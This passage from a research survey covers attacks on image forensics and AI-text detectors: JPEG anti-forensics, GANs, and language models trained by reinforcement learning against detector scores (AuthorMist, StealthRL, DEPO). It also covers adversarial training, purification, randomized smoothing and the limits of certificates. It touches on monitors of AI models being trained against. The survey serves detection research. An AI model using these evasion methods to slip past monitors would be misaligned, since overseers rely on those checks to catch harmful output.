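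The same step made the attack easier to detect with the general measurements. These come from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures, and describe how each pixel relates to its neighbors. SRM has 34,671 of them. Modern methods of hiding messages alter only about a tenth of the pixels, each by a single brightness level. Stamm and Liu's attack alters about 82% of the pixels, or 86% with the smoothing, often by much more than one level. The smoothing also removes most of the pixels that are brighter than the pixels on both sides or darker than both. Real photographs contain many such pixels, so their scarcity is a strong sign of the attack.

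An analyst gets this accuracy only by knowing about the attack in advance. Li, Luo and colleagues used the same measurements for every kind of processing, but they trained a separate classifier for each attack on thousands of examples of it. They also tested only the 2011 attack on JPEG traces, so the 99.97% doesn't apply to the newer attacks that had already appeared. *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics* describes a better way of smoothing the block edges, which evaded the detectors that look for those edges. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* describes an attack that adds noise adapted to each part of the picture, then adjusts the particular statistics that known detectors measure. It defeated existing detectors of compression and of attempts to hide compression, but reduced image quality somewhat. *Improved JPEG anti-forensics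 with better image visual quality and forensic undetectability* describes another attack, with a further step that removes much of the remaining grain but takes a lot of computation.

Defenders can respond by training a detector on attacked pictures from the start. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi did this in *Higher-Order, Adversary-Aware, Double JPEG-Detection via Selected Training on Attacked Samples* for a detector of double compression, which happens when someone opens a JPEG, edits it and saves it again. Training can't cover every attack, so they had to select some, and an attacker will prefer one they left out.

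### Which attacks are hardest to trace

In a survey of ways to mislead image forensics, Böhme and Kirchner draw two distinctions that help explain these results. The first is between targeted attacks, which exploit a weakness in a particular forensic tool, and universal attacks, which are meant to keep the picture plausible to any tool, including those the attacker doesn't know about. The second is between post-processing attacks, which clean up a forgery after it is made, and integrated attacks, which change how the forgery is made so that the trace never appears.

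| | Targeted | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Post-processing | Adding noise to JPEG coefficients to fill the gaps | Photographing the fake on a screen |
| Integrated | Steering a generator with one detector's scores, as TIGA does | Building a generator that reproduces all the statistics of real photographs |

Targeted post-processing is often the easiest attack to carry out, but it alters the image a second time and so leaves new traces for the analyst to find. The attacker has also checked the result against only one tool. In tests by Li, Luo and colleagues, the SRM measurements detected attempts to hide resizing, rotation or median filtering with more than 99% accuracy.

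Detectors did less well when the attack imitated the way a camera makes a picture. Raising the contrast of a photograph leaves gaps and spikes in its brightness values, and Li, Luo and colleagues tested two ways of hiding them. One of the two processes the picture much as a camera would, which makes it closer to an integrated attack. When the contrast changes were random, SRM detected that method with 73.0% accuracy and the other with 86.7%. This is a single comparison, but the reason for it probably applies more widely. Hiding a trace can itself be detected, and an attack that never creates the trace doesn't need to hide it.

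Böhme and Kirchner also distinguish a robust detector, which still works after ordinary processing, from a secure one, which still works when an attacker is trying to defeat it. The main detector that Carlini and Farid attacked was robust to compression and blurring, but far from secure. *WildFakeToolBench* falls between the two, because each of its tools applies processing that an honest user might also apply, but an attacker can try many tools and keep whatever evades detection.

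### When traces of hiding count as evidence

In the JPEG exchange, each attempt to hide a trace left another, but the new trace helped only the analysts who looked for it. An investigator who checked only for gaps between the coefficients would have kept missing the 2011 attack even after others could detect it. Someone had to study the attack, work out what it disturbed and build a new test.

Researchers often study only the attack or only the countermeasure. *SoK* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on anti-forensics from all areas of digital forensics. Of these, 36 covered only attacks, 57 only countermeasures and 30 both. Only 16 concerned images, video or sound, so the proportions may differ for those media. When one group publishes an attack and another publishes a countermeasure, each tested on its own pictures, it is hard to tell which side is ahead. For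 example, one specialized detector scored 93% in one paper and 74.5% in another.

Signs of processing are also weak evidence of forgery when honest people process their files too. Li, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish untouched photographs from those that had undergone any of eleven kinds of ordinary processing. It wrongly labelled about 2.4% of the untouched photographs as processed. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would flag a holiday picture as processed if someone had sharpened or resized it.

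The problem is worse when attacks are rare, as it is for a monitor looking for rare harms. If one picture in 10,000 has been attacked, a detector of hidden JPEG compression with the 99.97% accuracy above would raise about three false alarms for every correct one. An alarm is much more useful when an investigator has a reason to expect an untouched file. If a witness says a photograph came straight from the camera, any sign of smoothing or added noise contradicts that claim, even if the investigator can't tell what the processing was meant to hide.

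## Generators trained against a detector

Most of the attacks described so far start with a finished fake and change it until it passes. The attacker must repeat the search for every new picture, as in TIGA, which used 1,000 queries per face. An attacker can instead change the system that produces the fakes so that its output tends to pass. This takes more work at the start but very little afterwards. In a simple version, Carlini and Farid found one setting of StyleGAN's inputs that disguised any face. Training goes further by adjusting the generator's own parameters in response to a detector's scores. Something similar can happen when a developer lets a monitor affect an AI model's reward.

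### The game between a generator and a discriminator

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in 2014. Training a GAN alternates between a generator, which makes images, and a detector called the discriminator, which learns to tell those images from genuine ones. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator rates as genuine.

Let p(x) be the probability that the genuine source produces an item x, and q(x) the probability that the generator does. The discriminator receives equal numbers of both and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is genuine. Its training maximizes the sum, over all items, of

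p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative to zero for each item gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so the best discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

In the earlier example, 20% of genuine reviews and 30% of fake ones mention a discount. The best discriminator gives a review that mentions a discount a 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4 probability of being genuine, and gives any other review a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53. If the fakes matched the genuine reviews exactly, p and q would be equal and D would be 1/2 for every review. The total variation distance would then be 0, so no detector could do better than guessing.

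A generator trained against a discriminator can still be detectable. The argument that it becomes undetectable depends on having the best possible discriminator, but a real one is a network of limited size trained on a limited number of images. The generator only has to remove the differences that this network currently uses, so a detector trained afterwards can find others.

In 2020, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues trained the detector that Carlini and Farid later attacked. The only fakes in its training data came from one GAN, ProGAN, but it also caught fakes from another, StyleGAN, which had learned to fool its own discriminator. A likely explanation is that GANs build images with similar operations, which leave traces that training against a discriminator doesn't remove.

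### Rewarding a language model for a low score

A GAN can use the discriminator's gradient to adjust each pixel slightly. Text doesn't allow such small adjustments, so attackers use reinforcement learning. The language model writes several versions of a text, the detector scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the low-scoring versions. The attacker needs the scores but not the detector's parameters.

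If only the score counted, the model could earn a high reward by writing nonsense that the detector happens to pass. Attackers therefore often use a reward with two parts:

reward = evasion + w × similarity in meaning to the original text

Evasion is 1 minus the detector's score, and the weight w sets the trade-off between evasion and keeping the meaning. Attackers usually also subtract a penalty when the model's word choices drift too far from the original model's. Some use this penalty instead of the meaning term.

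The first clear result came from Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model continue each prompt twice, then trained it to prefer the version a detector rated as more human. They compare this to one round of GAN training in which only the generator improves. Less than a day of training lowered the AUC of an OpenAI detector from 0.84 to 0.63, and letting the model drift further from its original version lowered it to 0.30. The AUC of Originality, the strongest of the four commercial detectors they tested, fell from 0.99 to 0.62.

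The results for the other commercial detectors are less impressive. GPTZero and Winston had AUCs of only 0.57 and 0.53 on the model's text before training, and Sapling's AUC barely changed from 0.75 after training. The paper reports GPTZero's AUC after training as 0.57 in one place and 0.16 in another.

Nicks and colleagues also simulated a creative writing class. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector Originality caught 89% of the stories that a small chat model wrote. It caught 32% after the model had been trained for two hours to evade detection, and 23% after a second round. The AUC fell only from 0.94 to 0.85 in the first round, so the AUC alone understates the damage.

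*AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) trained a model to rewrite text from any source. The reward was the detector's score with a drift penalty, and it had no separate term for preserving meaning. GPTZero passed 4% of the machine-written texts as human before rewriting and 92% after the model trained against it had rewritten them. GPTZero's AUC on the rewritten texts was still 0.79, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but produced more false positives.

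### How much feedback the training needs

Nicks and colleagues noticeably weakened OpenAI's detector with about 10,000 queries. That many queries to a commercial detector usually cost less than $150. TIGA would have needed the same number for ten faces, whereas the trained language model can keep generating text without querying the detector again. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), training on about 7,000 samples significantly reduced the accuracy of several detectors, while the text stayed grammatical and coherent.

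A generator trained to evade a detector on one kind of text can also evade it on another. In another experiment, Nicks and colleagues used OpenAI's detector to score ChatGPT's answers to general instructions, and trained a Llama-2 chat model on the results. The detector's AUC on that model's essays fell from 0.83 to 0.43. Training on essays lowered it further, to 0.26.

A service could make this training require more queries by returning only verdicts, not scores. A pair of texts would then be useful only if one passed and the other didn't. If a detector catches 90% of a model's texts and its misses are independent, 18% of pairs meet this condition, and collecting 5,000 of them takes about 56,000 queries, compared with 10,000 when scores are available. If it catches 99%, collecting them takes about 500,000. Hiding the scores therefore protects a good detector much better than a poor one.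 But Nicks and colleagues, who didn't test this defense, note that users need the scores to judge how far to trust a verdict.

None of this limits an attacker who can download the detector. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a paraphraser against two public detectors at once. Training used about 240,000 scored paraphrases, eight for each of 10,000 texts in each of three passes. After training, the paraphraser needed no detector queries and only one attempt per text. AuthorMist still relied on a detector after training, because it wrote eight versions of each passage and kept the one with the lowest score.

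### What happens to the text

Nicks and colleagues had human raters compare 182 pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair from the original model and the other from the model trained against Originality. The raters preferred the original model's passage 61% of the time, so the training had lowered the quality of the text somewhat but hadn't ruined it. A model trained against GPTZero with too small a drift penalty lowered GPTZero's AUC to 0.06, but its text no longer made sense.

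StealthRL's paraphrases lost much of the original meaning. Its reward included a term for preserving meaning, but Ranganath and Ramesh gave that term a tenth of the weight of evasion. With four detectors each set to a false positive rate of 1%, an average of 97.6% of the paraphrases passed. A language model rated their similarity to the originals at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for ordinary paraphrases. On an automatic test of whether the two texts imply each other, they scored 0.32 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for ordinary paraphrases. Many of them would be useless to someone who needed the original content, so the share that evade detection and are still useful must be well below 97.6%.

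These paraphrases still scored 0.90 out of 1 on the similarity measure in StealthRL's reward. David and Gervais reported that AuthorMist kept similarity above 0.94, but they used a closely related measure, so their result is weak evidence that the meaning survived. AuthorMist did better on the test of mutual implication, where one version scored 0.83 in Ranganath and Ramesh's evaluation.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced the fixed weight on meaning with a minimum average similarity to the original text. Their method, DEPO, maximizes evasion while keeping similarity above that minimum. During training, the weight on meaning rises when similarity is too low and falls when it is above the minimum. They measured similarity word by word, which detects small changes better than comparing whole sentences.

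DEPO was trained against a classifier released with MAGE, a public collection of human and machine text. At a false positive rate of 1%, 95.7% of DEPO's paraphrases passed this classifier, compared with 27.6% of ordinary paraphrases that were about equally similar to the originals. Without the minimum similarity requirement, 99.5% of DEPO's paraphrases passed. Requiring DEPO to keep the meaning therefore made it only slightly less able to evade the classifier, at least by this measure of meaning. StealthRL's losses may have come largely from its choice of reward, although DEPO had to evade only one detector.

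Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, describe an entry to a competition in which teams had to generate text that would pass unseen detectors. They trained a small Llama model against a substitute detector, with no term for meaning in the training objective. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, the model repeated the same tokens. With a small penalty, it wrote readable text, but its answers were shorter than the original model's, averaging 374 words instead of 551, and had a less varied vocabulary. The model had found a narrow way of writing that passed the substitute detector, rather than learning to write like a person.

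### One detector or all of them?

David and Gervais trained a separate version of AuthorMist against each of six detectors and tested every version on all six. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts that passed the four commercial detectors.

| Detector used in training | GPTZero | Originality | Sapling | Winston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original machine text) | 4% | 0% | 2% | 33% |
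| GPTZero | 92% | 44% | 99% | 100% |
| Originality | 84% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Winston | 86% | 68% | 97% | 100% |
| Sapling | 41% | 8% | 98% | 99% |
| OpenAI's detector | 2% | 0% | 2% | 12% |

The version trained against Originality evaded all the detectors, while the version trained against OpenAI's detector evaded only that detector and one other open-source detector. OpenAI's detector had already classified all of the original machine text as human-written, so training against it probably left little room for improvement. Evading one detector can also make text easier for another to catch. OpenAI's detector classified as human-written only 19% of the texts rewritten by the version trained against GPTZero.

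Nicks and colleagues found a similar pattern. Training against Winston lowered its AUC to 0.20, but of the other four detectors in that test, only Originality's AUC fell noticeably, from 0.99 to 0.82. Training against Originality was less effective on Originality itself but worked better on other detectors. They attribute this to strong detectors relying on features that any accurate detector would use. Shared designs also matter, as in transfer attacks on images. Training against OpenAI's detector, which is built on the same kind of network as Originality, lowered Originality's AUC from 0.99 to 0.69 but hardly affected GPTZero or Sapling.

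Ranganath and Ramesh kept two detectors out of StealthRL's training. The table gives the share of machine-generated text that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Used in training | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | StealthRL | AUC, before and after StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 0.81, then 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% | 0.66, then 0.09 |
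| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% | 0.71, then 0.06 |
| MAGE classifier | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% | 0.98, then 0.89 |

Three of the four detectors missed most machine text even before the attack. Binoculars was also less independent of the training than it looks, because it and Fast-DetectGPT both score a text by how predictable it is to language models. StealthRL evaded both by making its text far less predictable than the original machine text. An AUC so far below chance means the text was still distinguishable from human writing, as were the paraphrases that Sadasivan and colleagues tested on DetectGPT. A detector that treated such extreme unpredictability as suspicious might catch much of this text, though it might also flag some unusual human writers.

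In Wang and colleagues' tests, DEPO improved on ordinary paraphrasing much more against the detector it had trained against than against three others. At the detectors' default thresholds, ordinary paraphrasing got 3% of texts past the training detector, the MAGE classifier, and DEPO got 73% past it, a gain of 70 percentage points. The gains against the other three were 11 points for OpenAI's detector, 17 for Fast-DetectGPT and 18 for Binoculars.

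The competition entry also transferred only in part, even though Tommasel and Rodriguez had chosen a sensible substitute detector, a smaller version of one of the previous year's best. The entry's text passed the substitute on 65 of 66 prompts when the program could try up to ten times, and on 39 with one attempt. But in the official results, against detectors they had never seen, their two submissions came sixth and seventh.

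A detector can remain almost unaffected if it relies on different evidence from the detector a generator was trained to evade. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) used a network that had learned to recognize human authors by their style to compare a text with 100 samples from the suspected language model. They trained three models against another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, and its average AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.35. The AUC of a third detector, Binoculars, fell by about as much, but the style detector's fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. Training directly against the style detector also left its AUC at 0.96.

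This detector had an advantage because its 100 samples came from the same model before the evasion training, and a defender often won't know which model an attacker started with. But the samples can't explain the whole result, because a second detector that had the same samples but compared meaning instead of style reached only about 0.67.

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built an attack that gets past the style detector. It rewrites each text in the style of a particular person, using examples of that person's writing, and is also trained to evade a detector built to recognize its own output. When tested on single documents, it evaded all nine detectors they tried. They argue that earlier attacks failed because there is no general human style to imitate, only the styles of individual people. The new attack still left small differences that became detectable over many documents. On Reddit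 comments, detecting it took about 50 documents, compared with 5 for a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT. On blog posts, which were less like its training data, detecting it took only 5.

Training against one detector therefore teaches a model to evade that detector and others that use similar evidence. It doesn't make the text identical to human writing, so a different kind of detector may still catch it. But the defender can't count on this if the attacker knows what evidence that detector uses.

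### Training detectors on evasive text

Defenders can also use this process. *RADAR* (2023) describes a detector trained in competition with a paraphraser. The paraphraser rewrites machine text to make it harder to detect, and the detector then trains on human text, the original machine text and the paraphrases. This setup resembles a GAN, except that the developer wants the detector rather than the generator.

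In tests by other researchers, rewriting machine text did not help it escape RADAR, but the detector made many mistakes. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) tested it on essays, including many by students writing in a second language. At its default threshold, RADAR caught 71% of machine-written essays and 79% of those that a commercial rewriting tool had disguised, but it also flagged 52% of the human essays. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 3% of the machine-written essays and 5% of the disguised ones, no better than guessing. Masrour and colleagues work for Pangram Labs, which sells a competing detector. Essays may also be especially difficult for RADAR. On another public collection, it caught about 62% of paraphrased machine text at the same false positive rate.

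Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that RADAR's training helped against attackers who had prepared for a different detector. The version of DEPO trained against the MAGE classifier got 36% of texts past RADAR, compared with 28% for the original machine text. When they trained a new version against RADAR, using a different collection of texts, the share that got past RADAR rose from 44% to 95%. On that collection, the new version got only 19% of texts past the MAGE classifier, compared with 86% for the version trained against that classifier.

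Masrour and colleagues took a simpler approach and added disguised text to an ordinary training set. They examined 19 commercial and academic rewriting tools, chose the most fluent, and ran both human and machine essays through them. They kept each essay's original label so that the detector couldn't treat signs of rewriting as proof of machine authorship. Disguised text made up only 0.68% of the training data, although they repeated it 18 times. When they also included the less fluent tools, the false positive rate rose from 3.5% to 6%.

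| Detector | Disguised machine text caught at a 5% false positive rate | Caught at the default threshold | False positive rate at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| GPTZero | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Their detector without disguised training text | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Their detector with disguised training text (DAMAGE) | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

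At the default threshold, the added training text seems to have raised detection by 24 percentage points, but it also raised the false positive rate more than tenfold. When both versions had a 5% false positive rate, the gain was less than 3 points, so most of the improvement at the default threshold came from flagging more text of every kind. Even before it was trained on disguised text, the detector was much better at identifying it than GPTZero and Binoculars were, so its size and other training data probably mattered more than the added text.

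Masrour and colleagues also attacked their own detector, DAMAGE. They collected disguised essays that had got past it and trained GPT-4o, a large model from OpenAI, to rewrite text in the same way. DAMAGE still detected 93.2% of the new model's output at the default threshold and all of it at a false positive rate of 5%. This is encouraging, but the attack was weaker than the others described here because the model only imitated earlier successes and never received the detector's scores on its own attempts. Masrour and colleagues also stopped after one round of training, whereas in the classroom experiment with Originality, a second round lowered detection from 32% to 23%.

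## Adversarial training and certified guarantees

Masrour and colleagues added a fixed set of disguised essays to their detector's training data. In adversarial training, the developer instead keeps attacking the detector while it learns, so that the training examples always target its current weaknesses. This can make a detector much harder to evade, but it gives no assurance about attacks that nobody tried. A certificate covers untried attacks too, but only for changes within a stated limit, and the limits that developers can certify are narrow.

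### Training against the worst change

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. The loss L is a number that gets larger the more the detector's score disagrees with the correct label y. Adversarial training replaces each training item x with the worst version an attacker could make of it:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

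The attacker solves the maximization inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimization outside them. Nobody can solve the maximization exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with a gradient attack such as PGD. In each round, a program alters a batch of training items in several gradient steps and then adjusts θ so that the detector classifies the altered items correctly. With a ten-step attack, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

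Adversarial training changes which evidence a detector uses. Suppose a generator makes certain pixels one brightness step lighter on average, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to eight steps. The attacker can then erase or reverse that difference, so a detector that computes a weighted sum does best to give it no weight. The detector has to rely on larger differences, which some fakes may not have.

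Serrano and colleagues tested a simpler version on their five deepfake detectors. They prepared attacked images in advance, made them 20% of the training set, and retrained each detector from scratch on FaceForensics++. The table shows the average success rate of their three attacks after retraining. Except where noted, the attacked training images came from a detector of the same design.

| Attacked images used in training | Same detector, FaceForensics++ | Different detector, FaceForensics++ | Same detector, Celeb-DF | Different detector, Celeb-DF |
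|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, prepared on several detectors | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, prepared on several detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Serrano and colleagues compared nine adversarial training strategies. All nine helped a great deal on FaceForensics++. On Celeb-DF, an unfamiliar dataset, seven raised the success rate of attacks prepared on the same detector, and four raised it for attacks prepared on a different one. Only the two strategies that used FPBA alone lowered the success rate in both cases, by at most 7 percentage points.

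The detectors performed about as well as before on unaltered images. Their AUC stayed at about 0.95 on FaceForensics++ and rose from 0.80 to between 0.82 and 0.83 on Celeb-DF. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had learned the specific traces of the attacks in their training data. The results for individual attacks fit this explanation. Against detectors trained only on PGD, PGD succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on FaceForensics++, but FGSM succeeded 7% to 43% of the time, depending on the detector. When the researchers trained on two attacks and tested the omitted third, it succeeded 30% to 36% of the time on the same detector. On Celeb-DF, the omitted attack always succeeded more often than it had before any adversarial training.

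The 1.1% figure applies only to attackers who have an old copy of the detector, because Serrano and colleagues prepared all their test attacks on the original detectors and none on the retrained ones. An attacker with the new copy could use its gradients to prepare attacks, and the experiment doesn't show how often those would succeed.

### Cleaning or randomizing the input

A defender can also purify each picture before running the detector, which means removing an attacker's changes while keeping the rest of the picture. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 3-by-3 block around it. This removes much of the finest detail, often including the generator's traces.

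Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, used the filter to recognize attacks rather than to correct the detector's verdict. They ran a detector on each image before and after filtering and measured how much its raw score changed. Filtering should change the score much more for an image whose pixels an attacker has tuned to the detector than for an ordinary picture. In a small pilot with one detector, the average change was 31 for attacked images and 0.85 for real ones.

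The method worked less well in larger tests. Kim and colleagues compared six detectors with the same backbone, and only EFFORT gave a useful signal on all four of their sources of attacked images. Its AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones was 0.81 to 0.98. After JPEG compression at quality 80, the AUC fell to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below, no combination of filters they tried gave a usable signal. The method would probably not work on many pictures that have passed through a social media platform.

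Compression had already made an earlier method unreliable. Kim and colleagues had trained a classifier on how eight detectors' scores changed when they cropped an image, and it recognized attacked images with an AUC of 0.98. But ordinary compression affected the scores in nearly the same way as the attacks did. On the competition's test images, the false positive rate was 6.7% for lightly compressed pictures and 87.2% for heavily compressed ones. Another method, which compared a detector's internal features with their usual values, was perfect on a pilot with 100 images of each kind but caught none of the team's 1,002 attacked images in the full test.

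The purification tests used three attacks: PGD, FGSM and BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. None of them tried to keep the score steady under filtering. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attack tailored to EFFORT might get past both the detector and the check. Such an attack seems likely to work, because Hussain and colleagues had already found changes to video frames that survived random blurring and resizing.

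Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, combined a form of adversarial training with randomized testing. For each training image, they try three edits from a set of six kinds and train on the version that the detector gets most wrong. This is a coarse form of the maximum in the formula above, taken over three edits instead of all small changes. In use, the detector averages its scores for three versions of the picture with slightly different cropping, brightness and compression. An attacker can't know in advance exactly which versions will be used.

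The detector's AUC was 1.0000 on unaltered images and on all six kinds of edit, which included recompression, slight warping and replacing natural grain with artificial grain. At the threshold Fatima and colleagues chose, its accuracy was at least 99.2% in every case. But the detector had been trained on the same six kinds of edit, and the researchers didn't test gradient attacks or attacks designed for this defense. The test set had only 240 images, 118 of them genuine. Even with no false alarms on 118 images, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, which is 25 times the rate Cunningham and colleagues aimed for.

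*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the general problem with defenses of this sort. A failed attack shows only that the defense withstood that attack, and stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had looked sound.

### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen and colleagues improved a method that turns any classifier into one with a provable guarantee. To classify an item, the defender does the following:

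1. Make many copies of the item and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on each copy.
3. Take the majority verdict.
4. From the number of copies that got this verdict, calculate a cautious lower limit, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets it.
5. If p is above 1/2, certify the verdict within a radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

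Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. The radius R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The majority verdict stays the same for any change smaller than R, whatever method the attacker uses. The estimate of p has a small chance, usually set at 0.1%, of being too high because the sampled copies were unrepresentative.

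The proof rests on overlap. When an attacker moves the item by δ, the cloud of noisy copies around it moves by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of copies with a given verdict can't change very much. The worst case is a classifier whose boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. For that classifier, the share falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. The result stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius is possible if p is all the defender knows about the classifier.

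With σ = 0.5, brightness running from 0 to 1, and p = 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Changing every value in a colour image 224 pixels square by one brightness step is a distance of √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It does cover a one-step change to any 58% of the values, which would include the attack in which Carlini and Farid flipped the lowest bit of 4% of the pixels. It wouldn't cover their patch of visible noise if the patch changed 1% of the values by a quarter of the brightness range each, a distance of about 9.7. Compression and resizing can also move a picture much further than 1.16 without visibly changing it.

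### How far a certificate can reach

A defender can lengthen the radius by changing the voting rule. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, study safety filters that flag an item when more than a share τ of its noisy copies look unsafe. The certified radius for a flagged item is then

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

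With the same σ and p, the radius rises from 1.16 to 1.80 if only 10% of the copies must look unsafe, and falls to 0.52 if 90% must. A developer who has to keep false alarms very rare may need a high τ, and would then get a smaller guaranteed radius.

Certificates also have a limit that no choice of τ can remove. Suppose a fake differs from an otherwise identical genuine picture by one brightness step in every value, a distance of 1.52. If the detector certifies the fake as fake within a radius of 1.80, the genuine picture lies inside that radius, so the detector must flag it too. More generally, when a detector gives two items different verdicts, their certified radii can't add up to more than the distance between them. This follows from the definition of a certificate, so it holds for any method of producing one. If only a faint trace separates a fake from a genuine picture, a detector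 that tells them apart can certify only a small radius around each.

Noise makes this harder still. A standard deviation of 0.5 is about 127 brightness steps, while the trace in the example is a single step. A dog is still recognizable under heavy noise because its shape covers many pixels. A detector that knew the generator's exact pattern could also add up the evidence over the whole picture, but a learned detector has to find patterns that vary between pictures and generators. The defender could use less noise, but the radius would be smaller. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, R is 0.023, hardly more than the distortion of 0.02 that got half the fakes past the detector in Carlini and Farid's experiments. Saberi and colleagues' theorem about noise and detection describes the same conflict.

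Certified accuracy, the share of test items that a classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius, shows how much accuracy is lost to smoothing even when the evidence is strong. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the figure at 0.5 to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. These results are for object recognition. In detecting fakes, the diffusion model could easily remove the generator's traces along with the noise.

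### Computation, large images and rounding errors

Smoothing requires evaluating many noisy copies of each item, usually 100,000, according to Voráček and Hein (2022) in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Even if all 100,000 get the same verdict, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.81σ, and with 100 copies the limit falls to about 1.5σ. A company that monitors millions of actions would have to run its judge on every copy of each action, when running a capable judge even once is already expensive.

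The guarantee also weakens as images get larger. R limits the total change, so if an attacker spreads the change evenly over an image's d values, each can change by at most R/√d. With R = 1.16, that is 0.76 of a brightness step in an image 224 pixels square, but only 0.17 of a step in one 1,024 pixels square. Cohen and colleagues argue that people can still recognize the contents of a larger image under more noise, so the defender can increase σ, and the radius grows with it. This helps with shapes, which cover more pixels in a larger image, but it is less clear that it helps with a trace in the relation between neighboring pixels.

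Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two smaller ones by taking different pixels for each. They smooth the two separately and combine the results into a radius of

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities for the two halves. If each half still gave the right verdict on 99% of its noisy copies, the radius in the example would rise from 1.16 to 1.64. For object recognition this is a reasonable hope, because neighboring pixels are mostly alike. For a forensic detector, splitting the image might break up the evidence.

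Rounding errors can also make a certificate false. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer stores a limited number of digits. After it adds noise to a value and rounds the result, the last digits can still contain information about the original value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that uses this information. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a brightness of 210/255, but the classification was different at a brightness of 0, which is 0.82 away. They then built a classifier for small photographs that had a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images, although an attacker could change the classification of every image by altering it by at most 1.

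They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass a safety inspection. They provide a corrected procedure that needs almost no extra computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so the error probably matters little unless someone exploits it.

### Certificates for fake speech and watermarks

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) reports that certification of fake-speech detectors remains largely unexplored. It presents a method that gives a weaker guarantee than smoothing. The method applies an edit such as a pitch shift to a recording many times with random settings, collects the detector's scores, and calculates an upper limit on the probability that a random setting leads to a wrong verdict. It can also calculate an upper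 limit on the probability of a wrong verdict on a speech generator's output, by drawing random texts and voices. Testers can therefore check a detector against any generator they can run, even one that was absent from the detector's training data.

But attackers don't choose their settings at random. Suppose Kushnir and colleagues' method shows that at most 0.1% of settings fool the detector. If the true figure is 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 random settings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and a deliberate search could be quicker. The editing tools in *WildFakeToolBench* showed how much more effective an attacker's best choice can be than the average one.

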